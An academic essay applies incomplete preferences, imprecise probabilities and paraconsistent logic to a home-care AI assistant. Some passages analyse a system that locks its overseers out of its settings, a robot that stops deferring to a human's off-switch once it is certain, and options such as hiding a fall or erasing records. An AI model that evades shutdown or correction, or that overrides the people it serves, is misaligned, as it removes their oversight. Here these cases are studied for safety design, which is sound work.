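The second conjecture looks doubtful for a system that keeps a set of valuations. Suppose the assistant could lock the care agency out of its settings, and doing so would raise its results by a point on both welfare and autonomy. Locking the agency out would then be better at every weight, however wide the range. Conflicting valuations restrain a system only if they conflict over the harmful act itself. The conjecture's exception is also very broad, because people who can switch a system off threaten almost any objective it might have. This is the case that most worries safety researchers.

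### Forced choices that look like mistakes

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, start from the data that designers use to train reward models. Annotators usually have to pick one of two answers, even when they can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues assume that these annotators settle on a weight between the competing values, which varies from question to question. They draw the weight from a beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, with mean t and strength s. The higher s is, the less the weight varies.

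Let d₁ be the amount by which option x beats option y on the first value, and d₂ the amount by which it beats y on the second. When s is large, the probability that the person picks x is approximately

P(x over y) ≈ Φ( (t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|) ), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose the resident's weight on welfare varies around 0.55 with a strength of 25, so that τ is about 0.1. T beats K by 5 points on welfare and loses by 7 on autonomy. The numerator is −0.4 and the denominator is about 1.19, so the resident picks T about 37 percent of the time. T beats D, the needlessly detailed call, by 0.5 on both values, so changing the weight doesn't change T's lead. The denominator is therefore zero, and the resident never picks D over T.

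A learner that assumes a single utility function plus random error will treat some of these choices as mistakes, though none of them are. It will infer that K is better and that the resident chooses wrongly 37 percent of the time. If it assumes the same amount of error for every pair, it will also predict that the resident picks D over T about 34 percent of the time, because the gap between their scores is only slightly larger.

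The argument depends on people often facing pairs of options they can't compare. There is good evidence that their answers are unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that in two datasets of human ratings, typical annotators, not just a few careless ones, are routinely inconsistent across similar prompts. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reports an older experiment in which 48 percent of 104 people favoured an option when they chose directly, but only 12 percent of 170 others favoured it in a matching task, where people adjust one option until it is as good as the other.

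Unstable answers don't prove that the options are incomparable, though. A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, points out that options can be comparable even when the values behind them share no scale. For example, refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better for humanity than explaining it, however one weighs helpfulness against harmlessness. The post recommends asking annotators which answer is better in one overall respect, such as benefit to humanity. This would probably settle many easy cases, but it seems less useful for the fall, since the resident and the daughter could both answer with the family's good in mind and still disagree.

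### When a robot has reason to defer

Benavoli and colleagues use *assistance games* to connect these apparent mistakes to safety. In these games, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn that utility from the person's behaviour. The robot can carry out a new action, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this version in 2017 as the off-switch game.

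Suppose calling the daughter is worth either 4 points more or 4 points less than saying nothing, and the assistant thinks both are equally likely. Calling and saying nothing both have an expected value of 0. If the resident always knows which is better, deferring to the resident is worth 2, because the call goes ahead only when it helps. Now suppose the assistant is certain the call is worth 4 and believes the resident wrongly refuses one time in ten. Deferring is worth 3.6, so the assistant calls without asking.

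Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version of this:

| | Robot is uncertain of the person's utility | Robot is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Person makes no mistakes | deferring is always optimal | deferring is as good as the best alternative |
| Person sometimes makes mistakes | it depends on the case | deferring is never optimal |

Forced choices can move a person from the top row to the bottom one. An assistant that is certain of the average weight, 0.55, scores K at 5.7 and T at 5.3. If it expects the resident to pick T 37 percent of the time, it values deferring to the resident at about 5.55. That is less than K's 5.7, so it keeps the confidence without asking.

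Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and had a robot learn from them by four methods. The robot never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate, as a standard neural network does. It sometimes deferred under the other three methods, which tracked uncertainty and differed fairly little in their results. The simulations used one utility function per person, so they test the effects of uncertainty, not incomparability. They mostly confirm what the theorem implies.

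The theorem implies that the problem comes at least as much from certainty as from forced choice. An assistant that doubts its estimate of the weight may still gain by asking a resident it considers unreliable. A designer could therefore accept the argument so far and respond by adding uncertainty to a single utility function.

Benavoli and colleagues think the designer should also let people mark two options as incomparable by choosing both. In one demonstration, their program recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 such choices among 60 items, up to changes that preserve each function's ranking. They give the robot a separate payoff for each utility function and prove that if the person makes no mistakes, no alternative is better than deferring to that person, whether or not the robot is uncertain.

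This restores the top row of the table, but in a weaker form. Suppose the assistant knows all the scores, and the resident allows a call only if it is better on both values. If the assistant defers, no call is made, which scores 3 for welfare and 9 for autonomy. Calling at once scores 8 and 2. Neither option is better on both values, so the assistant may defer, but it may also call without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that a robot takes no action when its options are incomparable, and only this extra rule stops the assistant from calling. A different rule, such as a coin toss, could let it call without asking.

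The results also assume that asking places no burden on the person. If each message does, a robot that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. Disagreements about the facts between the robot and the person also undermine the guarantees, as Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge. If the assistant's sensors suggest a head injury and the resident feels fine, they may disagree about the call even if they weigh welfare and autonomy in the same way.

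They give the command to shut down absolute priority instead of relying on incompleteness, so no number of useful tasks can outweigh it. They also argue that a system doesn't have to learn with sets of probabilities just because people's preferences are incomplete. Their program used ordinary probabilities to learn two utility functions, which together represented the incomplete preferences.

### What an optimiser cannot recognise

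In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025, revised 2026), Wang argues that current AI agents can't distinguish hard choices from other choices, which Wang calls the "Identification Problem". An agent with several objectives usually either maximises a weighted sum or computes a *Pareto front*. A weighted sum ranks every pair of options, so it can't represent two options as incomparable. A Pareto front is the set of options for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another.

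In the home-care case, the Pareto front consists of T, K and U (urging the resident to tell the daughter). The front would be the same whether T and K were incomparable or exactly equal, as they are if 7/12 is the only defensible weight. The front can also include options that are clearly worse, as in Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Suppose the home-care assistant could also hide the fall from the visiting nurse, an option that scores 0 on welfare and 9.1 on autonomy. K scores higher overall at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7, but the new option is still on the front because it scores 0.1 points higher on autonomy.

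This seems right about both methods, but it concerns how designers use them. Maximality permits roughly the Pareto front when every weight from 0 to 1 is allowed, while a weighted sum allows only one weight. The range from 0.4 to 0.7 lies between these extremes, and optimisation doesn't prevent a designer from using it.

Language models are a harder case for Wang, since they can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that they are predicting text and playing a decision-maker, not weighing objectives of their own. Wang adds that a model's hesitation doesn't identify a hard choice, because probabilities of 50 percent each could also mean that the options are equally good or that the model doesn't know which is better. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that one ranking may not describe these models well. The models chose between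 jokes and between people whom a driverless car could sacrifice, but they also compared city populations, which have a correct order. Several orderings could therefore come from ignorance as well as from conflicting values, which supports Wang's point about hesitation. It is less clear why a model would need objectives of its own to label other people's hard choices accurately.

Wang gives three reasons why the problem matters. The first, the *blockage problem*, is that a system with one exact weight can't accurately represent values that allow several. Even if all the experts are certain that any weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is permissible, the system will still treat one weight as correct. A defender of single scores can reply that the system's choice is permissible. At 0.55 the assistant keeps the confidence, and the experts don't object. The reply is weaker if it matters who makes the choice,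 because the assistant gives no sign that the resident could reasonably have wanted something else.

The *untrustworthiness problem* concerns whether people would trust a machine to make hard decisions. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Wang thinks we would distrust someone who found that choice easy, and might distrust a machine for the same reason. Wang accepts that people already rely on ordinary programs that never find anything hard, but answers that AI agents are more general and less closely supervised. Another difficulty is that a designer could make a system express hesitation without changing how it chooses, which might earn it undeserved trust.

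The *unreliability problem* overlaps with Benavoli and colleagues' argument. If someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, they may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking about it, and the choice looks the same in the data. This problem seems the strongest of the three reasons for incomplete values, because it can lead a system to learn a preference that nobody had.

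### A unanimous jury of reward models

Wang's proposed solution builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's comparison of permissible orderings to a jury. The agent contains several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all score the same option highest, the agent prefers it, and if they all score the options equally, it is indifferent. If they disagree, the choice is hard.

With four models, the home-care case comes out like this:

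| Weight on welfare | K | T | T with a small improvement | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.55 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.60 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.65 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

The models split two against two over T and K, so the agent reports a hard choice. Adding 0.1 to T on both values doesn't change any votes, as the small-improvement test requires. All four models rank T above D, so that choice is easy. Averaging the models, as ordinary ensembles often do, would favour K over T by 5.55 to 5.45 and hide the split.

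The result depends on which weights the designer includes. Models with weights of 0.50, 0.53, 0.55 and 0.57 would all favour K, so the agent would report an easy choice. The unanimity rule also has trouble with equality. If a shopper has an exact exchange rate between apples and oranges, models with slightly different rates will disagree about two equal baskets of fruit, and the agent will report a hard choice. Wang objects to Pareto fronts because of a similar problem: they can't tell whether the shopper finds two baskets equal or incomparable. To avoid this, the designer has to know in advance that only one rate is permissible, because the ensemble can apply that knowledge consistently to new options but doesn't provide it.

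Wang wants each model to represent a permissible way of weighing the objectives. If engineers instead train several models on the same data from different random starting points, the models may disagree because the data are limited, and the agent will report a hard choice when it actually lacks information. Wang has not tested the proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

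Even a working ensemble would leave what Wang calls the "Resolution Problem" unsolved. Wang thinks, much as Laitinen and Sahlgren do, that AI agents cannot settle a hard choice by rethinking their priorities as people can. Wang also doubts that removing this limit would be wise, since a system that revises its own objectives might do so in ways nobody wants.

### Whether people can report incomparability

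Benavoli and colleagues want annotators to be able to say that two options are incomparable. Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale. Annotators would have to distinguish incomparability from indifference and from not knowing, which even philosophers find difficult. A small group of trained experts could probably do it, but they wouldn't represent the public.

When someone chooses several options, the choice alone doesn't show whether they are indifferent between the options or can't compare them. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, the economist Georgios Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many products as they liked from each of 50 menus. Most of them came close to maximising a utility function with at least one tie, and typically more than three, so people can evidently choose several products sensibly when allowed to. But Gerasimou treats choosing several products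 as a sign of indifference, while Benavoli and colleagues treat choosing both options as a sign of incomparability.

However, annotators may not need the concept. A designer can run the small-improvement test on the annotators' ordinary choices, which would at least show whether they were indifferent.

Forced choices may also contain more information than Wang allows. On Benavoli and colleagues' model, a torn resident wavers between T and K but never picks D over T, whereas a careless resident sometimes does. A learner could look for this difference if its model let the amount of error vary between pairs.

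It would need answers from the same person, though. If a designer pools single answers from many people, annotators who each have a fixed weight can produce the same 37 percent as one resident whose weight varies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related proof that no number of comparisons between two options can reveal the mix of preferences in a group. Identifying the mix requires people to rank at least three options at a time.

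## Objections from repeated choices and from paralysis

So far the home-care assistant has made one choice at a time. Over an evening it makes many, and a rule can permit a foolish series of choices even when each choice is sensible on its own. Philosophers have pressed this objection most strongly against sets of probabilities, so bets are the easiest place to begin.

### Two bets on one toss

A bookmaker offers you two bets on the same coin toss, first A and then B. You know nothing about the coin, so your probability of heads is the whole interval [0, 1].

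| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

You know from the start that both offers are coming, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about the coin between the offers. If the probability of heads is q, A is worth 15 − 25q and B is worth 25q − 10. Someone with a single probability refuses A only if q is at least 0.6 and refuses B only if q is at most 0.4, and so always takes at least one bet. On your interval, however, each bet could be worth anything from −10 to 15, and refusing it is worth 0. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit you to refuse A and then B. You end with nothing, although taking both bets would have earned 5 however the coin landed.

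*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) uses these bets to argue, by elimination, that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. Permissive rules let you refuse both bets, which Elga thinks no rational person would do. A strict rule, such as betting as if your probability were the midpoint of your interval, avoids that result but brings back the false precision. With Elga's own interval of 10 to 80 percent, you would have to value a ticket that pays $100 on heads at exactly $45, a price your evidence can hardly justify if it can't justify a probability of exactly 45 percent.

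Elga also considers three subtler proposals. The first is that refusing A narrows your interval to between 60 and 80 percent, so that B becomes attractive. The second is that refusing A commits you to a plan to take B. The third is that each refusal is rational alone but refusing both is not. He rejects narrowing because it changes your opinion without any new evidence. By the same reasoning, if you could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho would have to make you confident of rain.

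Elga argues against appeals to plans and sequences with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused bet A and is now considering bet B. In another, B is the only bet on offer. Accepting or refusing B has the same consequences for her in both situations, so Elga thinks she can't be rationally required to accept it in one but free to refuse it in the other. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans about as plausible as one against breaking mirrors.

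Elga admits he has no further argument for the premise that refusing both bets is irrational, and asks readers to picture someone doing it. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the usual rule against choosing a dominated option doesn't apply here, because you never face a single choice between taking both bets and taking neither.

### Looking one bet ahead

If you applied Γ-maximin to each bet separately, you would refuse both, since either could be worth −10. But you know that B will be offered after A, so you can work backwards. If you have taken A, you will also take B, because the two bets together guarantee 5, while A alone could be worth −10. If you have refused A, you will refuse B, because B alone could be worth −10, while refusing it is worth 0. Your first choice is therefore between 5 and 0, so you take A.

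In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend Γ-maximin against Elga. Chandler proves that if you follow Γ-maximin and look ahead, you will not refuse both bets, whatever your interval. The proof assumes that you remember your first choice, know your own probabilities, and are certain that you will later choose rationally and hold the same opinion of the coin. Under the same conditions, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still permit refusing both bets.

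Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that Γ-maximin escapes the argument but points out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. In Roger White's painted coin example, a glance at the coin widens the probability of heads from 1/2 to [0, 1]. Before the glance, bet B is worth 2.5. After it, B's lowest value is −10, so you would refuse the bet and get nothing. You would therefore pay almost 2.5 to bet without looking.

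Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to every defence that relies on looking ahead. People with imprecise probabilities waver, and might accept a bet at ten o'clock and refuse it five minutes later, having learned nothing. If so, they can't predict what they will do about B while they are deciding about A. This seems a good objection to Γ-maximin as an account of people. It is weaker against a program that applies the rule exactly, which can calculate its own next choice. It is strong again if the program picks at random among permitted options, or if it is a language model whose answers change with the wording of the question.

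### Acting on one member of the set

The philosopher Sarah Moss compares these problems to moral dilemmas. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) explains her view that a person with imprecise probabilities "identifies with" one probability in their set and acts on it. The person may later identify with a different one, but only rarely and not as a strategy. On any one probability, at least one of Elga's bets is worth taking, so someone who identifies with the same probability throughout won't refuse both.

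The comparison helps explain why people disagree about whether refusing both bets is a mistake. Sartre's student could leave to join the Free French and return to his mother a week later. Each decision would be defensible when he made it, but together they would do little good for either cause.

Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud have proposed other rules that also forbid a series of choices if no single probability makes the whole series best. Bradley objects that all three proposals forbid some choices that many people find reasonable. In the earlier urn, a third of the marbles are red and the rest are blue or yellow. Someone might prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue and, for a second draw, a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue", choosing the known odds both times. No single probability makes both choices best, because red beats blue only if the probability of blue is below 1/3, and "not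 red" beats "not blue" only if it is above 1/3.

Bradley considers this a serious objection to the proposals, because accommodating such choices is a common reason for using sets of probabilities. A similar restriction would affect the home-care assistant. Urging the resident to tell the daughter (U) is better than telling the daughter directly (T) only at weights below 0.55, and better than keeping the confidence (K) only at weights above about 0.617. An assistant that had to act on one weight all evening could not choose U over T and then U over K.

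### A worse phone call in two permitted steps

Moral conflicts can produce a similar loss without any bets. Suppose the weight on welfare can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, and the assistant has scheduled an eight o'clock call to tell the daughter. At six, the resident asks it to drop the call, and it switches from T to K. At seven, the care agency asks it to read the daughter the whole incident report, which amounts to D, the needlessly detailed call, and it switches from K to D.

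Maximality permits the switch from T to K, because K scores higher than T at weights below 7/12, and the switch from K to D, because D scores higher than K at weights above 0.625. But D scores 0.5 less than T at every weight, so maximality would have ruled D out if the assistant had considered all its options together.

A *money pump* is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the person making it, that leaves the person worse off overall. The loss can be much larger than 0.5. K leads T by 2.2 points when w = 0.4, so the assistant may exchange T for a version of K up to 2.2 points worse than the original. T leads K by 1.4 points when w = 0.7, so it may then exchange that for a version of T up to 3.6 points worse than the one it started with. Maximality also permits further rounds of trades.

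But maximality doesn't require these trades either. An assistant that changed its plans only for something better at every weight would have kept T. This policy avoids bad trades but can miss good ones. Someone who followed it would refuse both of Elga's bets, first A and then B, because neither is better than refusing at every probability. The policy also makes the outcome depend heavily on which plan the assistant happened to have first.

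### Keeping a plan and remembering past options

Another remedy, which philosophers call *resolute choice*, is to plan the whole evening and keep to the plan. At six, the assistant would compare the possible endings T, K and D, reject D, and settle on, say, K. At seven it would refuse to switch to D, though it could have chosen D over K if the agency's request had been the first of the evening.

To do this, the assistant has to know at six that D may come up, and it needs a way to bind itself to a plan. Chandler argues that rationality doesn't require people to have that ability, since rationality doesn't determine which options they face. A designer can build the ability into an assistant. Deciding what should release the assistant from its plan is harder. A new symptom should, but the same request from another person probably shouldn't. If the plan still binds the assistant after people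 change their minds, they will find the assistant harder to correct.

Another rule relies on memory instead of foresight. Under this rule, an agent never takes an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. At seven, the assistant refuses D because T, which it already turned down, is better at every weight. The rule also handles Elga's bets if it covers combinations of choices. Holding both bets is worth 5, and you turn down that option when you refuse A. Refusing B as well would leave you with 0, which is worse, so you have to take B.

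The assistant must store every option it has turned down, or at least those that no other stored option beats at every weight. If it restarts between six and seven, or if a second copy handles the agency's request, the protection is lost unless the record carries over. The assistant must also rescore the old options when the facts change, since T may score very differently once the resident complains of a headache.

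Sometimes the rule would forbid every available option. Suppose the assistant has switched to K when the daughter arrives, and the only options left are D and E (erasing the record). Both are worse than T at every weight, so the designer has to make an exception. Bradley notes a related problem for Sud's rule, under which people should avoid first steps that belong to a bad series. In an example from the economist Peter Hammond, every available first step is part of such a series.

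Both remedies make the choice between K and D depend on what happened earlier, which is what Elga objected to in Sally's case. That objection seems less serious for a designer, who wants a program that serves the resident well over a whole evening, than for Elga, who asks what a perfectly rational person must do at each moment. Defenders of resolute choice point out that people who keep their plans sometimes satisfy their desires better than people who don't.

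Narrowing is also more plausible for values than for beliefs. Choosing a jacket doesn't affect whether it rains, but on Ruth Chang's view a person's commitment can create a reason. If the assistant discarded every weight above 7/12 when it switched to K, K would beat D at all the remaining weights. But the switch may have been arbitrary, and narrowing would turn it into a lasting judgment about the resident's values.

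An assistant can follow the memory rule without acting as if its preferences were complete. For example, it may swap K for T, swap T back for K, and then refuse to swap K for T+, the slightly improved call. If its preferences were complete, the first two swaps would mean that it ranked K and T equally, so it would have to prefer T+ to K. But its choices still follow the memory rule, because it has never accepted anything worse than an option it turned down.

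A resolute assistant comes closer to having complete preferences. During one planned evening, it acts as if it had a single ranking. On another evening, it may adopt a different plan for the same options, and a small improvement to T need not change which plan it adopts. Mahtani similarly argues that plans and sequences can keep a person's bets consistent within a series while leaving them free to vary from one series to the next.

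### When almost everything is permitted

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that a person with imprecise probabilities will find options incomparable and be unable to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these models are partly meant to represent such incomparability. The decision rule called maximality doesn't stop anyone from acting, though it may rule out too few options.

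In the home-care case, conflict between the two values isn't enough to cause this, because T still beats D and K still beats E even if w can be anything from 0 to 1. Uncertainty about consequences is more damaging. Suppose each option could also have long-run effects on the family worth anything from −5 to 5 points, and nobody knows how the effects of one option relate to those of another. No option leads any other by as much as 10 points, so every pair becomes open, and under maximality the assistant may erase the record. Some of this damage is avoidable, since T and D are both phone calls to the same person, and if their long-run effects are the same, T still beats D.

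The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that the problem is severe for people who want to do the most good over the very long term. The indirect effects of their actions may matter most and are nearly impossible to foresee, a condition known as *cluelessness*. Maximality may therefore not support the priorities that many of them defend.

Anthony DiGiovanni defends indeterminate beliefs in *Should you go with your best guess?*, a post that draws on joint writing with Jesse Clifton. One of its examples is whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might restrain only the careful developers and help the reckless ones. Someone could think hard about this without concluding that a pause is more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it, or that the two are equally likely. If the number of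 signatures on an open letter in favour of a pause rose from nearly 34,000 to 40,000, that would be slightly more evidence for a pause, but it need not settle the question.

Such a person can't leave the choice open by keeping a single probability distribution and making it wider, as a common reply recommends, because even a very wide distribution has one average. An even spread over weights from 0.1 to 1, for example, has the same average as one from 0.4 to 0.7, so the assistant would still decide to keep the confidence.

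Another reply is to keep the set but assign a probability to each member. Suppose the assistant considers only the weights 0.4 and 0.7. K ranks above T if the assistant gives 0.7 a probability of 60 percent, but T ranks above K if the probability is 62 percent. DiGiovanni answers that there is often no privileged way to choose such numbers, and that declining to choose them preserves the information that there are no further reasons to go on. He concedes that the boundaries of a set are also somewhat arbitrary, but argues that a set involves less arbitrariness than a single distribution. This seems right for the home-care case, where fairly large changes to the boundaries leave the same pairs undecided.

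Defenders of best guesses can say that people have to act anyway and that their choices reveal what they really think. But a choice doesn't have to rest on a forecast. According to DiGiovanni, someone who can't rank two options by their total consequences can still choose between them for other moral reasons, such as a constraint against certain kinds of act. DiGiovanni therefore blames the permissiveness mostly on trying to judge actions by all their consequences for everyone.

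That answer helps the assistant, since a rule against destroying records would exclude E without any forecast about the family. It helps less where the additional reasons also conflict. As a designer adds more such rules, the set of valuations contributes less to the final decision.

### Whether the fault lies in the set or in the rule

The lost 5 points and the permission to erase the record both depend on how the agent chooses, not only on its use of a set. Someone who looks ahead and uses Γ-maximin takes both bets, even with the same interval for the coin. In the case with unknown effects on the family, Γ-maximin still selects U, because those effects lower every option's lowest score by 5.

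The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that sets could be a correct model of belief even if no good decision rule existed for them. It reports that Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets. They also note that an argument like Elga's would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets. A 2026 forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, endorses his conclusion and uses it to dismiss an argument that impartial altruists have no grounds for preferring any action. This dismissal is too quick, because Elga himself has conceded that Γ-maximin escapes his argument.

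This defence helps a designer less than it helps a philosopher of belief. A home-care assistant has to make decisions as well as represent its uncertainty accurately, so a set of weights is worth storing only if some acceptable rule uses it. If every acceptable rule made the assistant act on one exact weight, the designer could store only that weight. The memory rule avoids this problem because it blocks the switch to D but still lets the assistant choose T or K, or ask the resident.

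## Logics that tolerate contradictory moral judgments

The memory rule, like the other rules so far, compares options by valuations that are each consistent, so it doesn't help when a single source contradicts itself. Suppose the care agency adds two privacy clauses to its policy. One permits staff to tell relatives about any fall, and the other forbids them to tell relatives anything a resident wants kept private. The policy now supports both "telling the daughter is permissible" and "telling the daughter is not permissible". If the home-care assistant reasons from this policy with classical logic, the contradiction affects far more than its decision about whether to call the daughter.

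### How a contradiction proves everything

Four lines lead from the two clauses to a duty to destroy the record of the fall:

1. Telling the daughter is permissible.
2. Telling the daughter is not permissible.
3. Telling the daughter is permissible, or the assistant ought to erase the record. (from 1)
4. The assistant ought to erase the record. (from 2 and 3)

Line 3 follows because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. Line 4 uses *disjunctive syllogism*, the rule that "A or B" and "not A" together imply B. The same four lines could prove any other claim, including that the assistant ought to double the resident's tablets and that it ought not to.

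The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* credits C. I. Lewis with this argument for explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails every statement. It distinguishes an inconsistent theory, which contains some contradiction, from a trivial one, in which every statement holds. Explosion makes every inconsistent theory trivial, but people who notice a contradiction in their own views don't usually reason this way. In an example from Alan Weir, a political leader believes that war is always wrong but has to enter one to save lives. It would be absurd for the leader to conclude that the army may as well bomb civilians.

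To block explosion, a logician has to reject at least one step of Lewis's argument. Most reject disjunctive syllogism.

### Four values

Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn developed the best-known logic of this kind in the 1970s. Its basic idea is that support for a statement and support against it are independent, so a statement can have either, both or neither. As Přenosil (2021), in *Four-valued logics of truth, non-falsity, exact truth, and material equivalence*, recounts, Belnap wanted a way to handle information from many sources that might be incomplete or contradict one another. Jakl (2025), in *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, writes each value as a pair, with 1 for support and 0 for none. (The entries could also be degrees of support.)

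| Value | For | Against | Example under the agency's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | The assistant may remind the resident to take tablets. |
| Both | 1 | 1 | The assistant may tell the daughter. |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | The assistant may water the plants. |
| False | 0 | 1 | The assistant may erase the record. |

"Not" swaps the two entries, so it turns true into false and false into true but leaves "both" and "neither" as they are. "A and B" has support for it if A and B both do, and support against it if either does. "A or B" has support for it if either does, and support against it only if both do. These rules give two tables:

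| and | True | Both | Neither | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | Both | Neither | False |
| **Both** | Both | Both | False | False |
| **Neither** | Neither | False | Neither | False |
| **False** | False | False | False | False |

| or | True | Both | Neither | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | True | True | True |
| **Both** | True | Both | True | Both |
| **Neither** | True | True | Neither | Neither |
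| **False** | True | Both | Neither | False |

Surprisingly, "both" and "neither" combine to give "false". Take "the assistant may tell the daughter and may water the plants", where the first part is "both" and the second is "neither". Nothing in the policy supports watering the plants, so nothing supports the whole statement, and the clause of the policy that counts against telling the daughter also counts against the whole. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) verifies this result with a computer proof checker and describes it as a pessimistic resolution of two incompatible kinds of ambiguity. The result matters to designers because an assistant that reports only the combined value will show a plain "false" where the policy has a contradiction and an omission.

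Belnap also ordered the values in two ways. The truth order runs from false up to true, with "both" and "neither" in between and unranked against each other. The information order runs from "neither" up to "both", with true and false in between. If the agency had added the permissive clause on Monday and the privacy clause on Tuesday, "The assistant may tell the daughter" would have gone from true to "both", which is lower in the truth order but higher in the information order.

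An argument is valid in this logic if its conclusion is at least true, meaning true or both true and false, whenever all its premises are. Suppose "telling the daughter is permissible" is both, and "the assistant ought to erase the record" is false. Lines 1 and 2 of Lewis's argument are then both, and so is line 3, since "both or false" is both, but line 4 is false. The step to line 3 is still valid, as *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) notes, so the step that fails is disjunctive syllogism, which leads to line 4. It fails because line 3 is supported only through its first half, and support against that half doesn't remove the support for it.

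### What the logic gives up

An assistant can use disjunctive syllogism to find a resident's tablets. If they are in the kitchen or the bathroom, and they aren't in the kitchen, the assistant should look in the bathroom. Belnap–Dunn logic doesn't allow this inference, even when there is no contradictory information about the tablets, because "the tablets are in the kitchen" might still be both true and false.

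Many rules of the form "if A, then B" fail for the same reason. Classical logicians can define such a rule as "not A, or B". With that definition, the assistant could no longer use the rule "if the resident falls, log the fall" to conclude from a fall that it should log the fall. The usual solution is to add a separate "if" that allows this inference.

The law of excluded middle, that every statement of the form "A or not A" holds, fails as well. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) calls logics without it *paracomplete*. No statement built from "and", "or" and "not" is valid without premises, because if every simple statement is neither true nor false, so is every compound. Similarly, if every simple statement is both true and false, so is every compound, which means that the premises in any set can all be at least true (true or both)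 together. A classical reasoner can find an error by deriving a contradiction, but this logic allows contradictions, so the assistant needs a separate check that reports any statement with the value "both".

Přenosil examines versions of the four-valued logic in which a valid argument must preserve exact truth, so the value "both" is no longer good enough. These versions recover disjunctive syllogism, but they also bring back explosion, because a statement and its negation can never be exactly true together and so anything follows from the pair.

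### Classical reasoning where nothing conflicts

Graham Priest's *Logic of Paradox* (LP) removes the value "neither" but keeps the same tables for "and", "or" and "not". Excluded middle holds again, but disjunctive syllogism still fails, since the assignment that refuted it used only "both" and "false". Because LP requires some support for or against every statement, it suits a policy that contradicts itself but covers everything, and is a poor fit for the plants. *Tolerating Inconsistencies* (Mishra and Sarma, 2022) uses a version of LP with an added "if A, then B" that is false whenever A is at least true and B is false, so rules such as the one about logging falls work normally.

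The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa took another approach, which limits explosion to statements that are supposed to be consistent. In the first of his systems, C1, "A is consistent" is shorthand for "not (A and not A)". Later systems, the *logics of formal inconsistency*, usually have a separate symbol for it, ∘A. Vaz and Coniglio (2025), in *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFI's*, give the main axiom:

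∘A → (A → (¬A → B))

A contradiction implies everything if the statement involved is marked as consistent, but not otherwise.

The mark also restores disjunctive syllogism. Suppose the designer marks "the tablets are in the kitchen" as consistent, and the assistant's premises are that the tablets are in the kitchen or the bathroom and that they are not in the kitchen. If they were in the kitchen, this would contradict the second premise, and because the statement is marked, the axiom would imply everything, including that they are in the bathroom. The only other case is that they are in the bathroom. The assistant can therefore conclude that they are in the bathroom.

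The designer then has to decide which statements to mark. If the assistant marks the one about telling the daughter, explosion returns. If it marks too few, it can't find the tablets. *Adaptive logics*, which Diderik Batens and colleagues developed in Ghent, offer a way to avoid this problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their rules of inference can change as a proof goes on. An assistant using one could treat every statement as consistent until a contradiction appeared, then withdraw the conclusions that depended on the contradictory statement. That seems close to how a sensible person would read the agency's policy. But the assistant may act on a conclusion before it finds the reason to withdraw it.

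### Why conflicting obligations explode

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation and permission, in which OA means "it ought to be that A". Let t stand for "the assistant tells the daughter", and suppose the agency requires telling while the resident's request creates a duty not to tell. The assistant then has two conflicting obligations, Ot and O¬t. These are not contradictory by themselves, because the negation of Ot is ¬Ot, "it is not the case that the assistant ought to tell", rather than O¬t. One could therefore accept both obligations without accepting a contradiction, as long as no further principle made a contradiction follow from them.

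*Standard deontic logic* contains such principles. Vaz and Maruchi (2025), in *Modeling deontic inconsistencies in moral dilemmas*, define it as classical logic with three additions:

- O(A → B) → (OA → OB)
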